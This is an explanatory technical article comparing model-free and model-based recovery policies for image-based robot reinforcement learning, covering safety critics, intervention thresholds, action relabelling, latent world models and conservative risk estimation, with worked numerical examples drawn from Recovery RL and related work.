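# Model-based and model-free recovery policies for image-based control

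## Recovering from danger when the robot sees only images

A recovery policy is a controller that takes over from a robot's main controller, the task policy, when danger is near and tries to bring the robot back to safety. It is most needed while the robot learns a task by trial and error (reinforcement learning), because early attempts are clumsy and a single collision can damage the robot or anything around it. The task policy pursues only the task's reward, while the recovery policy tries only to lower the risk of a constraint violation, which means entering a state the designers have forbidden, such as a collision or a toppled block.

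In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used the da Vinci Research Kit, an expensive surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms that do not follow commands precisely. The arm had to bring its tip to within 2 mm of a target, from either of two starting points, without touching the red 3D-printed obstacles in between. The policies received only images from an overhead colour camera, shrunk to 48 by 64 pixels, so they were not given the distance from the tip to the nearest obstacle. The experimenters also had an estimate of the tip's position from the arm's own sensors, but they used it only to check whether the arm had reached the target.

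### What an image does not give

A controller given the coordinates of the tip and every obstacle could find the distance to danger by subtraction, but with only images, a network has to infer that distance from pixels. It also has to infer speed, which a single frame does not show, and contact, which may change only a handful of pixels at this resolution. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna et al., 2021) names this as one of the main reasons why learning safely from images is so much harder than learning from positions.

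Methods that plan usually first pass the image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a short vector of numbers called the latent state. A common way to train the encoder is to pair it with a decoder, a second network that has to rebuild the image from the latent state, so the latent state has to retain most of what the image shows. Wilcox and colleagues compressed each frame to 32 numbers this way.

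Whatever the encoder drops is lost to every network that reads the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this effect in a simulation where a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block, visible only in the camera image. They trained the planner's encoder to predict the next latent state and recover the action taken, but not to reconstruct the image. They then made 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action, differing only in the block's position, so that the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A safety classifier on the planner's latent state told apart none of the pairs. Its threshold let through about 2% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those in which the block was the cause. The same kind of classifier separated 86% of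 the pairs when it used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. These results come from one simulated maze and one model.

In other cases the image itself lacks the information needed to foresee danger, and no choice of recovery method can fix that. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax pass 72°C. A safety controller that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it in time in every trial. They estimated that the colour image resolved about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and the infrared image 80%. They also had the arm tilt an opaque bottle of rice. The colour camera showed a spill once it had happened, but the model could not tell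 a full bottle from an empty one, so it gave a low probability of spilling to more than half of the movements that went on to cause a spill.

### The decision problem

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Thananjeyan and colleagues add a signal c that equals 1 if a state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when c = 1, because someone has to stop and reset a real robot after a crash. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose discounted probability of violation, from the start of the episode, stays below a chosen threshold.

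The image version uses the camera frame as the state. This simplification fails for the rice bottle, because two identical frames can lead to different futures.

A yes-or-no signal is much easier to supply than a graded measure of danger. On the da Vinci arm, a small network detected collisions from the arm's current readings and joint positions. But the signal gives no warning before a violation, so the robot also needs offline data, which are transitions recorded before learning starts, some of them containing violations. For the surgical arm, the experimenters collected 6,000 transitions, 649 of them with violations, by placing the tip at random and driving it towards the nearest obstacle. The data need not show the task succeeding. They let the robot learn what a crash looks like under supervision, so that it causes fewer crashes later on its own.

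A threshold above zero allows some crashes. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* because a limit on expected violations still allows a rare catastrophe in a single run. They require the probability of failure to be zero. Nobody can guarantee that when the robot has to learn the dynamics from images, so Thananjeyan and colleagues accept a small probability of failure.

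### The safety critic

A violation signal that stays at 0 until impact can't help a robot avoid the impact. A safety critic gives earlier warning by using this signal to train a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation from a state and an action. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced the form that most later work uses.

Let γ (gamma) be a discount between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the expected sum of all violation signals from now on, each multiplied by γ once for every step it lies ahead:

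Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …]

The first term is the signal for the current state, c. Everything after it is γ times the same sum begun one step later, which is the value of Q at the next state s′ and the next action a′. Since the episode ends on a violation, nothing follows a state with c = 1, and a factor (1 − c) removes the remainder there:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

At most one signal per episode can equal 1, so Q never exceeds 1, and with γ = 1 it equals the probability of ever violating the constraint. Training needs only recorded transitions. For each one, the right-hand side is computed with a slowly updated copy of the network and used as a target, and training minimizes the squared difference between this target and the critic's output. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate to err towards caution.

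The critic's risk estimates depend on which policy supplies the action a′. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the critic learns from everything the robot ever did, including its random early behaviour, even a careful action looks risky, because reckless ones follow it in the data. They therefore train the critic under the policy that it already restricts. Thananjeyan and colleagues do the equivalent by training it under the combination of task policy and recovery policy that drives the robot, so the estimated danger of the same action in the same state falls as the recovery policy improves.

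### A worked example, and the two settings

Suppose the robot's current course will certainly end in a collision k steps from now. Then c = 0 at every step before the impact, the equation multiplies by γ each time, and an accurate critic's value is γ to the power k. In a simulated maze that the robot saw only through images, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.65 and a threshold of 0.1 for their reactive recovery policy. Six steps before impact, the value is 0.65⁶ ≈ 0.075, which is below the threshold, so the task policy keeps running. Five steps before impact, it is 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.116, and recovery starts.

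On the surgical arm the settings were 0.55 and 0.05. Recovery again starts at five steps, because 0.55⁵ is 0.0503, just above 0.05, while 0.55⁶ is 0.028. The planning version in the image maze, with 0.6 and 0.05, also starts recovery at five steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned these values for the ratio of task successes to violations.

If a collision has only an even chance of happening, the critic's value is half what it would be for a certain collision. With a discount factor of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.1, recovery then starts three steps before the collision, where the value is 0.137, because at four steps it is only 0.089. The threshold therefore combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would come, and the critic's output alone does not separate them.

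Raising γ makes the critic flag danger earlier. If γ is too high, the critic flags so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to distinguish, as Thananjeyan and colleagues saw when they plotted their critics. Results can also be sensitive to the threshold. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested a critic of Srinivasan's type on a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Over 50 runs, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced violations only from 28% to 22%, while the share of runs in which the arm never finished the job rose from 4% to 70%. Thananjeyan and colleagues had found their own method fairly tolerant of the threshold once γ was fixed, on a similar block task without images, but a threshold that works on one robot can't be assumed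 to work on another.

### The recovery set and the switch

The recovery set contains every pair of state and action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold. At each time step the rule is as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action for the current image.
2. The critic scores that image together with that action.
3. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot executes the proposal.
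4. If the score is above it, the robot discards the proposal and executes the recovery policy's action.

The cycle then repeats with a new proposal, so the task policy can regain control after a single step. The critic scores actions, not just states, so that the switch can happen before the robot executes a bad action. A critic that scored states alone could trigger the switch only after the robot had reached a dangerous state.

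Srinivasan and colleagues had no recovery policy. Their method rejects proposed actions above the risk threshold and samples another from the same task policy. This works as long as the task policy can still produce a safe action. When the robot is heading straight for an obstacle, it may not be able to, and a separate policy trained only to lower risk is then useful. A separate recovery policy also means the task policy doesn't have to be trained on both reward and safety, which Thananjeyan and colleagues argue tends to make a single policy worse at the task.

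### Training on the proposed action

Switching to the recovery policy raises the question of which action to store in the task policy's training data. Suppose the task policy proposes moving left, towards an obstacle, but the recovery policy moves the arm right instead, and the robot collects some reward. The training data could pair that result with either the proposed move left or the executed move right.

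When the task policy proposes "left" but the recovery policy moves the robot "right", Thananjeyan and colleagues record "left" in the task policy's data, which they call relabelling. They store the same time step in a second dataset with the action "right". The critic and the recovery policy learn from that dataset because they must learn what the executed movement does. If the task policy also learned from "right", its data would not connect its proposal with the result, and it could keep proposing "left" indefinitely. When the team switched relabelling off in a 2020 simulation, the robot hardly ever completed the task.

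The task policy can also be seen as acting in an altered environment, where dangerous actions have harmless effects. Oh and colleagues later proved that if the safety filter is treated as part of the environment, a policy that is optimal there, run through the same filter, earns as much in the long run as the best policy that is safe by itself. The proof requires a perfect filter that never changes and steps in only when an action would leave the largest region in which safety can be maintained. A learned critic and recovery policy are neither perfect nor fixed, and Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their altered environment shifts even within an episode. The theorem therefore supports the idea of relabelling but gives little indication of how well it works with a poor critic.

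The 2022 survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative, storing the executed safe action with its reward. This accurately records what happened, and the survey considers it suited to algorithms that can learn from actions other than their own. Thananjeyan's task policy is trained with such an algorithm, so the team could have done the same.

Relabelling causes a problem at deployment, because a task policy trained without the consequences of its dangerous proposals does not learn to stop making them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) concluded that an earlier kind of override has to stay on after training ends.

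### A plan or a reflex

The simplest way to choose a recovery action is with a reactive network, which takes the image and outputs an action in one pass. Training adjusts the network until the critic rates its actions as low risk. This is called model-free recovery because it doesn't require predicting what will happen next.

Model-based recovery predicts the results of actions before the robot takes them. A latent dynamics model, which recent papers call a world model, is a network that takes the current latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. By feeding its output back in, it can predict the results of a whole sequence of actions without moving the robot or generating images. Its errors also feed back in, so the gap between prediction and reality tends to grow with each step (prediction drift). *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution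 Failures* (2025) shows a model in which the imagined robot jumps from a failure region to a safe state.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses such a model to choose actions. It searches for a good sequence of H actions, where H is the planning horizon, executes the first, and repeats the search from the new image. For recovery, Thananjeyan and colleagues search for the sequence with the lowest sum of the critic's risk estimates over the predicted steps. They use H = 10 in the image maze.

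Planners commonly search with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences at random, scores them with the model, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. Thananjeyan and colleagues drew 400 sequences, kept 40 and did this five times, so their planner scored about 2,000 sequences for every recovery action. Some planners search again after each action, but the one that Mootz and colleagues use first carries out all five actions of its plan, unless its safety filter has made the ball brake in the meantime.

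Recovery actions can come from a planner or a reactive network, and both can be trained from the same recorded crashes and the same critic. The planner uses part of the data to learn a model that predicts future states, then evaluates the critic at several predicted states each time it chooses an action. The reactive network uses the critic only during training, so its recovery depends on having already learned the right response.

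There are four main methods. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two, a reactive recovery policy trained without a model and a planner that minimises the critic's estimate of risk over latent predictions. They suspected that planning copes better with a faulty critic. Wilcox and colleagues also plan, but require each plan to end in the safe set, a learned approximation of the states from which the robot has completed the task before. Nakamura and colleagues combine the model-based and reactive approaches in a latent safety filter. *AnySafe* (2025) defines this filter as a value function for how close the robot is to inevitable failure and a policy that steers away from it. Nakamura and colleagues train both on rollouts inside the latent dynamics model, and the policy then reacts at run time without planning.

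## The case for a reactive recovery policy trained without a model

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two recovery policies, a planner and a reactive network, but ran only the reactive one on the surgical robot.

### How the policy learns to lower risk

The network begins with three convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters over its input and halves the height and width. Together they reduce a frame of 48 by 64 pixels to a grid of 6 by 8 cells with 16 numbers in each. Further layers turn these 768 numbers into one movement command. The policy is deterministic, meaning the same image always produces the same action.

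Training follows DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as arm movements. Let π(s) be the policy's action for image s, θ the policy's weights and Q the safety critic. Training minimizes Q(s, π(s)) by gradient descent, and the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

gradient with respect to θ = (∂Q/∂a at a = π(s)) · (∂π(s)/∂θ)

The left-hand factor gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the estimated risk. The right-hand factor gives the effect of each weight on the action. Each training step changes the weights to move the action towards lower estimated risk. The violation signal reaches the policy only through the critic's slope with respect to the action.

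The task policy uses a different algorithm, which adds an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing actions with some randomness, to help the robot discover better ways of doing a task. Thananjeyan and colleagues left this bonus out of the recovery policy because they did not want it to explore widely. A random movement next to an obstacle can easily cause a collision.

They pretrain the policy for 10,000 steps on the offline data. In each step they update the critic on a batch of transitions, then adjust the policy to lower the critic's current output. Once the robot starts its task, they update both networks after every time step, using 1,000 transitions drawn from the offline data and everything the robot has executed since. On a simulated task of lifting a block out from between others, results were much worse when they skipped the pretraining. Results worsened far less when they froze the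 critic and the recovery policy after pretraining.

The policy minimizes the higher of the two critics' risk estimates because a single critic will underestimate the risk of some actions by chance, and minimizing its estimate would favor those actions. With two critics, an action scores as low-risk only if both estimates are low. Later methods use more critics. For example, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four and builds its training targets from the higher estimate of two drawn at random.

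### What the robot gains by not predicting

The most obvious advantage of a reactive policy is speed. The planner in the image maze computes about 20,000 predicted steps for every recovery action, whereas the reactive policy needs one pass through one network. A graphics processor can evaluate many sequences at once, so the difference in time is smaller than the difference in computation. Speed still matters, though, because with the settings used on the surgical arm, recovery starts only about five steps before an otherwise certain collision. In *SEVI*, a recent successor to Recovery RL, Shithil and Liu (2026) kept a reactive recovery policy and designed a critic that also needs only one pass, because they consider repeated passes too slow for real-time control.

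A reactive policy also doesn't need to predict images. The planner's decoder has to rebuild the whole frame, including parts unrelated to danger, and Thananjeyan and colleagues retrain the decoder, encoder and dynamics model for five epochs after every episode. The reactive policy's layers learn only from the gradient of the risk estimate, so training doesn't push them to represent the background. The ball-in-a-maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues gives this argument some support, since an encoder trained only on safety labels detected the dangerous block far better than the planner's encoder did. However, that experiment tested classifiers, not recovery policies.

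Model exploitation is another reason to leave the model out. If a dynamics model wrongly predicts that a movement passes an obstacle safely, a search over thousands of action sequences is likely to find and choose that movement. Shithil and Liu argue that such overly optimistic predictions are most likely near failures, because recordings of unsafe behaviour are scarce and the camera does not capture the full state.

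*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two safety critics. One scores only states and uses a simplified dynamics model to predict where an action will lead. The other scores the state and action together, without the model. When the real dynamics differed strongly from the model, the critic that used the model intervened either too early or too late to prevent a failure. The direct critic performed better, though only slightly under mild action noise. The comparison concerns when to intervene and uses a fixed model, so it is only indirect evidence about recovery with a learned model.

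### Recovering from a model's mistakes

Sometimes a robot needs to recover because a model-based plan has just failed, and planning the recovery with the same model risks repeating the mistake. *RecoveryChaining* (Vats, Jha and colleagues, 2025; first version posted October 2024) presents a model-free recovery policy for this situation.

The robot arm runs a chain of hand-designed controllers, such as pick, move and place, which are designed for known object positions. In one simulated task the arm has to put a box upright on a shelf, but its estimate of the box's position has random errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 cm along two axes. The controllers work reliably when the estimate is right, but when it is wrong, the arm grips the box off-centre and hits the shelf.

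A failure detector that the team wrote by hand triggers recovery. It stops the arm when the force on the gripper exceeds a threshold, and in a cluttered version of the shelf it also reacts when the arm topples or turns another object. Recovery therefore starts after contact, whereas in Recovery RL it is meant to start before contact. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure-Aware RL* that the word "recovery" covers both kinds of method and can mislead.

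Vats and colleagues first ran the controllers in simulation and recorded the states in which they failed, 100 of them for a task of moving a small loaf of bread between bins. Starting from those states, they then trained the recovery policy for 200,000 steps with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step the policy can make a small movement, such as 2 cm along one axis, or hand control back to any of the original controllers. After a handover the remaining controllers run to the end, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. The policy learns by trial and error from which states each controller can work again.

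The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in simulation, averaged over five training runs. The fourth column shows a version that replaces the handover with a learned estimate of the states from which the controllers work. The last column shows a policy that can make only the small movements.

| Task | Controllers alone | With RecoveryChaining | With learned estimate | With small movements only |
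|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread between bins | 70% | 90% | 76% | 70% |
| Box on shelf | 51% | 83% | 56% | 52% |
| Box on cluttered shelf | 38% | 57% | 43% | 41% |

RecoveryChaining removed about two thirds of the failures in the two simpler tasks and just under a third in the cluttered one. It also produced some recoveries that nobody had designed. When the bread lay against the wall of the bin, the arm pushed it away with its fingers before gripping it. When a box had tilted in the gripper, the arm moved deeper into the shelf before calling the place controller, so that the back wall pushed the box straight.

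The policy also transferred to a physical arm without further training. Vats and colleagues caused failures by giving the arm a wrong position for the shelf. The policy had trained only on a box, and it recovered in all five trials with the box, all five with a mustard bottle and four of five with a can.

These results support using a model-free policy after a model has failed, but they are weaker evidence about recovery from images because the policy received positions and forces rather than camera frames. It also trained in a physics simulator, which is itself a detailed model, and Vats and colleagues name this reliance as a major limitation. In the last column of the table, where the policy could not return to the model-based controllers, reinforcement learning made almost no progress because a policy limited to small movements hardly ever reached a reward.

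### Where the critic has no data

A reactive recovery policy can only be as good as its critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often their recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. In the image maze, it was active in 72% of the violations with reactive recovery, so the critic had usually detected the danger but the robot still crashed, sometimes perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the surgical arm, the recovery policy was active in none of the violations, so every remaining collision happened while the critic rated the task policy's action as safe enough. Even so, the method was about three times as efficient at trading successes against violations as the next best method, over three runs each.

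Missed alarms are one kind of critic error. The training of the recovery policy adds another, because gradient descent follows the critic's slope into regions where no data have ever corrected it. Suppose the tip of the arm is between two obstacles, with the nearer one on the right. The action a ranges from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The experimenters collected offline data by driving towards the nearest obstacle, as they did on the surgical arm, so the data for this position contain only actions between 0 and 1. The true risk on those actions rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and the critic fits it perfectly with a straight line:

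Q = 0.30 + 0.20a

Left of 0, the true risk follows this line for a short distance and then rises steeply, because a hard move left hits the second obstacle.

| Action a | Critic's estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (in the data) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 (in the data) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| −0.25 (not in the data) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 (not in the data) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The critic's slope is 0.20 everywhere, so every training step moves the policy's action further left until it reaches the limit at −1. The estimated risk falls throughout, but the true risk falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.90, three times the risk of holding still.

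Taking the higher of two critics' estimates may not prevent this. A second critic trained on the same transitions might fit the line 0.32 + 0.16a, which gives 0.16 at −1. The higher of the two estimates at −1 is then 0.16, which is still lower than at any other action in the range, so the policy again chooses hard left. Online updates will correct the critic once the robot has executed the move, but the robot will probably collide in doing so. A planner that minimizes the sum of the same critic's estimates over several predicted steps has the same problem.

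### Raising the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, address this by making the critic overestimate risk on purpose. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data that lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions. For risk the sign has to be reversed. Their loss adds a penalty, with weight w, to the usual squared error:

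loss = w · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q − target)²

Minimizing this pushes estimates up on the actions that the current policy prefers and down on those in the data. If the critic could set its estimate for each action separately, the minimum would be

Q = target + w · (p/d − 1)

where p is how often the policy chooses the action and d is how often the data contain it.

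Suppose instead that 5% of the recorded actions are hard left and happened to end safely, so the target for hard left is still a misleading 0.10. The other 95% are holding still, with a target of 0.30. The policy chooses hard left 90% of the time. With w = 0.05, the estimate for hard left rises by 0.05 · (0.90/0.05 − 1) = 0.85, to 0.95, and the estimate for holding still falls by about 0.045, to roughly 0.255. Holding still now looks much safer, so the policy's gradient points back towards the data. The estimate for holding still ends up slightly too low because the penalty guarantees a cautious estimate only on average over the policy's choices.

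Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their critic in five simulated tasks, including steering a car past traps, pushing a block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk. It cut the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. An alternative with an ensemble of 20 critics also came close to zero failures, but later in training. Adding 1,000 labelled transitions before training on the car task reduced failures further. Even with a permitted failure probability of zero, quite a few failures occurred early on, while the critic was still inaccurate.

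The experiments used the critic to reject actions from the task policy, so they don't show directly how it would help a recovery policy. The switch compares the critic's estimate with a threshold, so the estimate's absolute level matters, whereas the recovery policy follows the estimate's slope, so only the ranking of actions matters. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws a similar contrast between reward and cost critics. Errors in a reward critic do no harm as long as they preserve the order of the actions, but underestimates in a cost critic can make a policy unsafe. Adding the same amount to every estimate would not help a recovery policy, but the conservative penalty can, because it raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions relative to those for familiar ones.

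Too much caution at the switch can also keep the robot from doing its task. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if the critic badly overestimates risk, no action passes the threshold and the robot stops, so they resample at most 100 times and then take the least risky candidate. In a method with a recovery policy, the robot would instead spend its time recovering. *COP-Q* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated locomotion tasks. A method with a single cost critic broke the safety limit on three of the robots, while two methods with cautious estimates had almost no violations but earned much less reward.

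More recent methods try to apply this caution only where it is needed. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost above a fixed threshold only for unsafe and unfamiliar actions. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions during training, so errors on those actions cannot spread through the training targets.

Shithil and Liu's critic estimates risk and uncertainty separately. For each state and action, it outputs the estimated risk and three numbers, ν, α and β, that describe how much evidence supports that estimate. The uncertainty is β / (ν · (α − 1)). With β = 1 and α = 3, strong evidence (ν = 10) gives an uncertainty of 0.05 and weak evidence (ν = 0.5) gives 1. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, so a high uncertainty could stop the hard move left from the example despite its low estimated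 risk.

However, the recovery policy is still trained to minimize estimated risk alone, without using the uncertainty. To keep it away from unfamiliar actions, Shithil and Liu recorded people steering the robot back from near-failures and trained the policy offline on those recordings. The algorithm, which is related to DDPG, adds a penalty for departing from the demonstrated action. In two simulated tasks and a real USB-insertion task, the whole system had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based methods.

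Li and colleagues also trained their recovery policy on demonstrations and then froze it, because failures were too rare in the data to keep updating it safely. They paired it with a world model that predicts when to intervene, and during training on real robots the combination reduced failures that needed human help by 73.1% on average. That figure combines the effects of the reactive policy and the world model. Data collection is also more demanding for both methods than for Recovery RL, because someone must demonstrate how to escape crashes, whereas Recovery RL can learn from recordings of crashes alone.

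## The case for planning recovery actions with a latent dynamics model

The planner that Thananjeyan and colleagues built for their image maze works out each recovery action only when the robot needs it.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the critic has just rejected the task policy's proposed movement. The planner then chooses a replacement:

1. The encoder compresses the current camera frame into a latent state.
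2. The planner draws 400 random action sequences.
3. The dynamics model predicts the latent state that follows the first action of a sequence, then applies the second action to that prediction, and so on for ten steps.
4. The safety critic rates every state along the way together with the action planned there, and the planner adds up the ratings.
5. The planner keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals (the elites), fits a bell curve to them for each action, and draws 400 new sequences from those curves.
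6. After five rounds of this, the robot executes the first action of the resulting plan and discards the rest.

Thananjeyan and colleagues write the quantity to minimize as

E[Q(s₀, a₀) + Q(s₁, a₁) + … + Q(s_H, a_H)]

where s₀ is the current state, every later s is the model's prediction from the state and action before it, and E averages over any randomness in those predictions. With H = 10 the sum has eleven terms, one for the current frame and ten for predicted states. They used H = 5 in two simple navigation tasks and H = 15 in the block tasks and in a maze where the robot knew its position.

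The total adds the critic's values across successive frames, so it can exceed 1 and is not a probability. If a collision is certain in five steps and γ is 0.6, as in the image maze, an accurate critic gives the current frame 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. Its values for the next five frames are 0.13, 0.22, 0.36, 0.60 and 1, and the six values sum to 2.38. The collision contributes to all six, and more as it gets closer, so plans that end in a crash stand out much more clearly than they would with a single estimate. Recovery starts about five steps before a certain collision, so a ten-step plan extends past the impact, and the planner can distinguish movements that avoid the collision from those that only delay it.

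### Training the model

The encoder has eight convolutional layers and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent number, from which it draws the latent state. The dynamics model is much smaller, with three hidden layers of 128 units. An encoder and decoder that work with a randomly drawn latent state in this way are called a variational autoencoder, and the usual loss for one with a dynamics model attached has three parts:

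loss = error in the rebuilt image + error in the predicted next latent state + w · (distance of the latent distribution from a standard bell curve)

The last part, with weight w, keeps the latent states close together, so a slightly wrong prediction still lands near states the decoder was trained on.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train the three networks together for 50 passes through the offline data before the robot starts its task. Joint training favours latent states that the small dynamics model can predict, whereas training an encoder only to rebuild images does not. They then train the critic separately on the same data. By contrast, they train the reactive policy in alternation with the critic, so it learns from risk estimates that are still changing.

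In tasks where the robot knows positions, the planner uses an ensemble of five dynamics networks, each of which outputs a range of outcomes. The image version uses one network that makes a single prediction, so disagreement between networks can't be used to identify when a prediction is a guess.

### How the critic scores a predicted state

The critic for image tasks is a convolutional network that takes a camera frame, but the dynamics model outputs latent states. Thananjeyan and colleagues do not explain how they connected the two, either in the final paper or in their earlier preprint. They could have decoded each predicted latent state into an image for the critic, or trained another critic that takes latent states as input. Decoding seems more likely, though neither paper confirms it. Their formula uses the same symbol for predicted states as for observed ones, which in the image maze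 are frames, and their decoder produces the kind of input the critic needs.

The reliability of the planner's scores depends on whether the critic rates decoded images or latent states. A critic trained on real frames may misjudge a decoded prediction, even if the latent prediction was good, because decoding can blur the image or drop a thin wall. A critic on latent states avoids this problem but depends on the encoder keeping the information needed to recognize dangerous states.

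More recent planners usually score latent states directly. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) uses a model with no decoder. Its encoder learns by predicting future latent states, with an added loss term that stops it from giving every image the same vector. The planner encodes an image of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted final state is closest to that encoding.

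Kim and colleagues train a classifier on the latent state that outputs a negative number for unsafe states and a positive one for safe states. One of the two safety controllers they test, model-predictive shielding, plans with the latent dynamics model at run time and needs neither a safety critic nor a trained recovery policy.

### Why looking several steps ahead can correct the critic

Suppose a robot near an obstacle can make one of two movements. One leads past a corner into open space, and the other into a dead end. The critic scores each movement from the current frame, then scores the states that the model predicts will follow it.

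| Movement | Now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the corner | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Into the dead end | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 2.35 |

The critic's estimates for the first step are wrong. A reactive policy that minimizes the critic's estimate for the current frame goes into the dead end, because the estimate is 0.20 there and 0.25 past the corner. The planner goes past the corner because the critic's later estimates outweigh the first error.

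This works for two reasons. The first is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the dead end's true risk is 0.10 higher at every step, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing single estimates picks the wrong movement about 24% of the time. Summed over five steps, the true gap grows to 0.50, while the standard deviation of the difference grows only from 0.14 to 0.32, so the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 6%. In the table, the gap also widens with each step, which makes a mistake even less likely.

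The other reason is that a critic is easier to train on states close to a collision. For the state just before a crash, the training target is a recorded 1. For a state five steps earlier, the target comes from the critic's estimate one step later, which in turn depends on the estimate after that, so errors can accumulate. By predicting the next few steps, the planner can use the critic's ratings of states near the danger instead of its rating of a state further away. This helps only as long as the model's predictions are accurate.

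Thananjeyan and colleagues offered this as the reason their planner did better than the reactive policy in the block tasks, but did not test it separately.

### When the critic is wrong at every step

The calculation above no longer holds if the critic makes the same error at all five steps of a path. The gap and the error both grow fivefold, so the chance of choosing the wrong movement stays at 24%.

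A critic that underestimates the risk in a whole class of images makes the same error at every step. Suppose all the collisions in its training data involve red obstacles, and someone puts a grey one in the workspace. The task policy heads for a red obstacle, the critic flags the risk, and the planner looks for a way out. A path into the grey obstacle gets a total risk score of 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.15. A safe path that passes a red obstacle at some distance gets 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.36. The planner steers into the grey obstacle even if the model predicts every position correctly. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because the critic would keep giving the wrong path low risk scores.

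The encoder can cause the same blindness by leaving an obstacle out of the latent state, as it did with the block in Mootz and colleagues' ball maze. Decoding the latent state doesn't solve the problem, because it contains no information about the obstacle.

The benefit of planning is less clear for unfamiliar actions. In the earlier example of the arm between two obstacles, the critic assigned a hard move left a risk of 0.10 when the true risk was 0.90. A planner would avoid the move if its model predicted the collision, because the critic would then assign the next state a risk close to 1. But the offline data contained no movement to the left, so the model would also have to extrapolate. Planning corrects the critic here only if the dynamics model generalizes to new actions better than the risk estimates do. That is plausible for a free-moving arm, where a move left mirrors a move right,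 but less plausible once the arm touches something.

The sum itself can also mislead the planner, because it has no term for the end of an episode. If a plan hits a wall two steps from now and γ = 0.6, an accurate critic rates its first three states 0.36, 0.60 and 1. Episodes end at a violation, so the model has little or no data on what happens afterward. It might predict that the robot passes through the wall, and the critic would then rate eight more states at 0.02 each, for a total of 2.12. A plan that stays close to a wall without touching it, at a steady 0.20, totals 2.20 over the same eleven terms, so the planner would choose the crashing plan. Counting every step after a predicted violation as 1 would fix this by raising the crashing plan's total to 9.96.

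Planning also can't help if the critic never triggers recovery, which is how the collisions on the surgical arm happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest also using the model to decide when to start recovery, by predicting one or more steps ahead and checking whether the robot would enter the recovery set. If the critic's output is 0.04 for the current action, just under the threshold of 0.05, but 0.30 for the state two steps later, the lookahead would start recovery in time.

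*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) measures the networks' errors and plans around them instead of relying on them to cancel. It uses conformal prediction, which bounds new errors using errors measured on data the networks did not train on. With 99 such measurements, a new error exceeds the 95th smallest at most 5% of the time, provided it comes from the same distribution. The method calibrates one bound for the dynamics model and another for the network that checks the constraints, then searches for plans that remain safe within both. It was safer and reached its goals more often than the world-model and safe-planning methods it was compared with. The same-distribution condition matters for a blind critic, because errors measured around red obstacles don't bound the errors around grey ones.

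### Learning from safe movements

Violations are rare in most recordings. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected 20,000 offline transitions for the task of lifting a block out from between others, and 363 of them contained a violation. In the image maze, 3,466 of 20,000 did.

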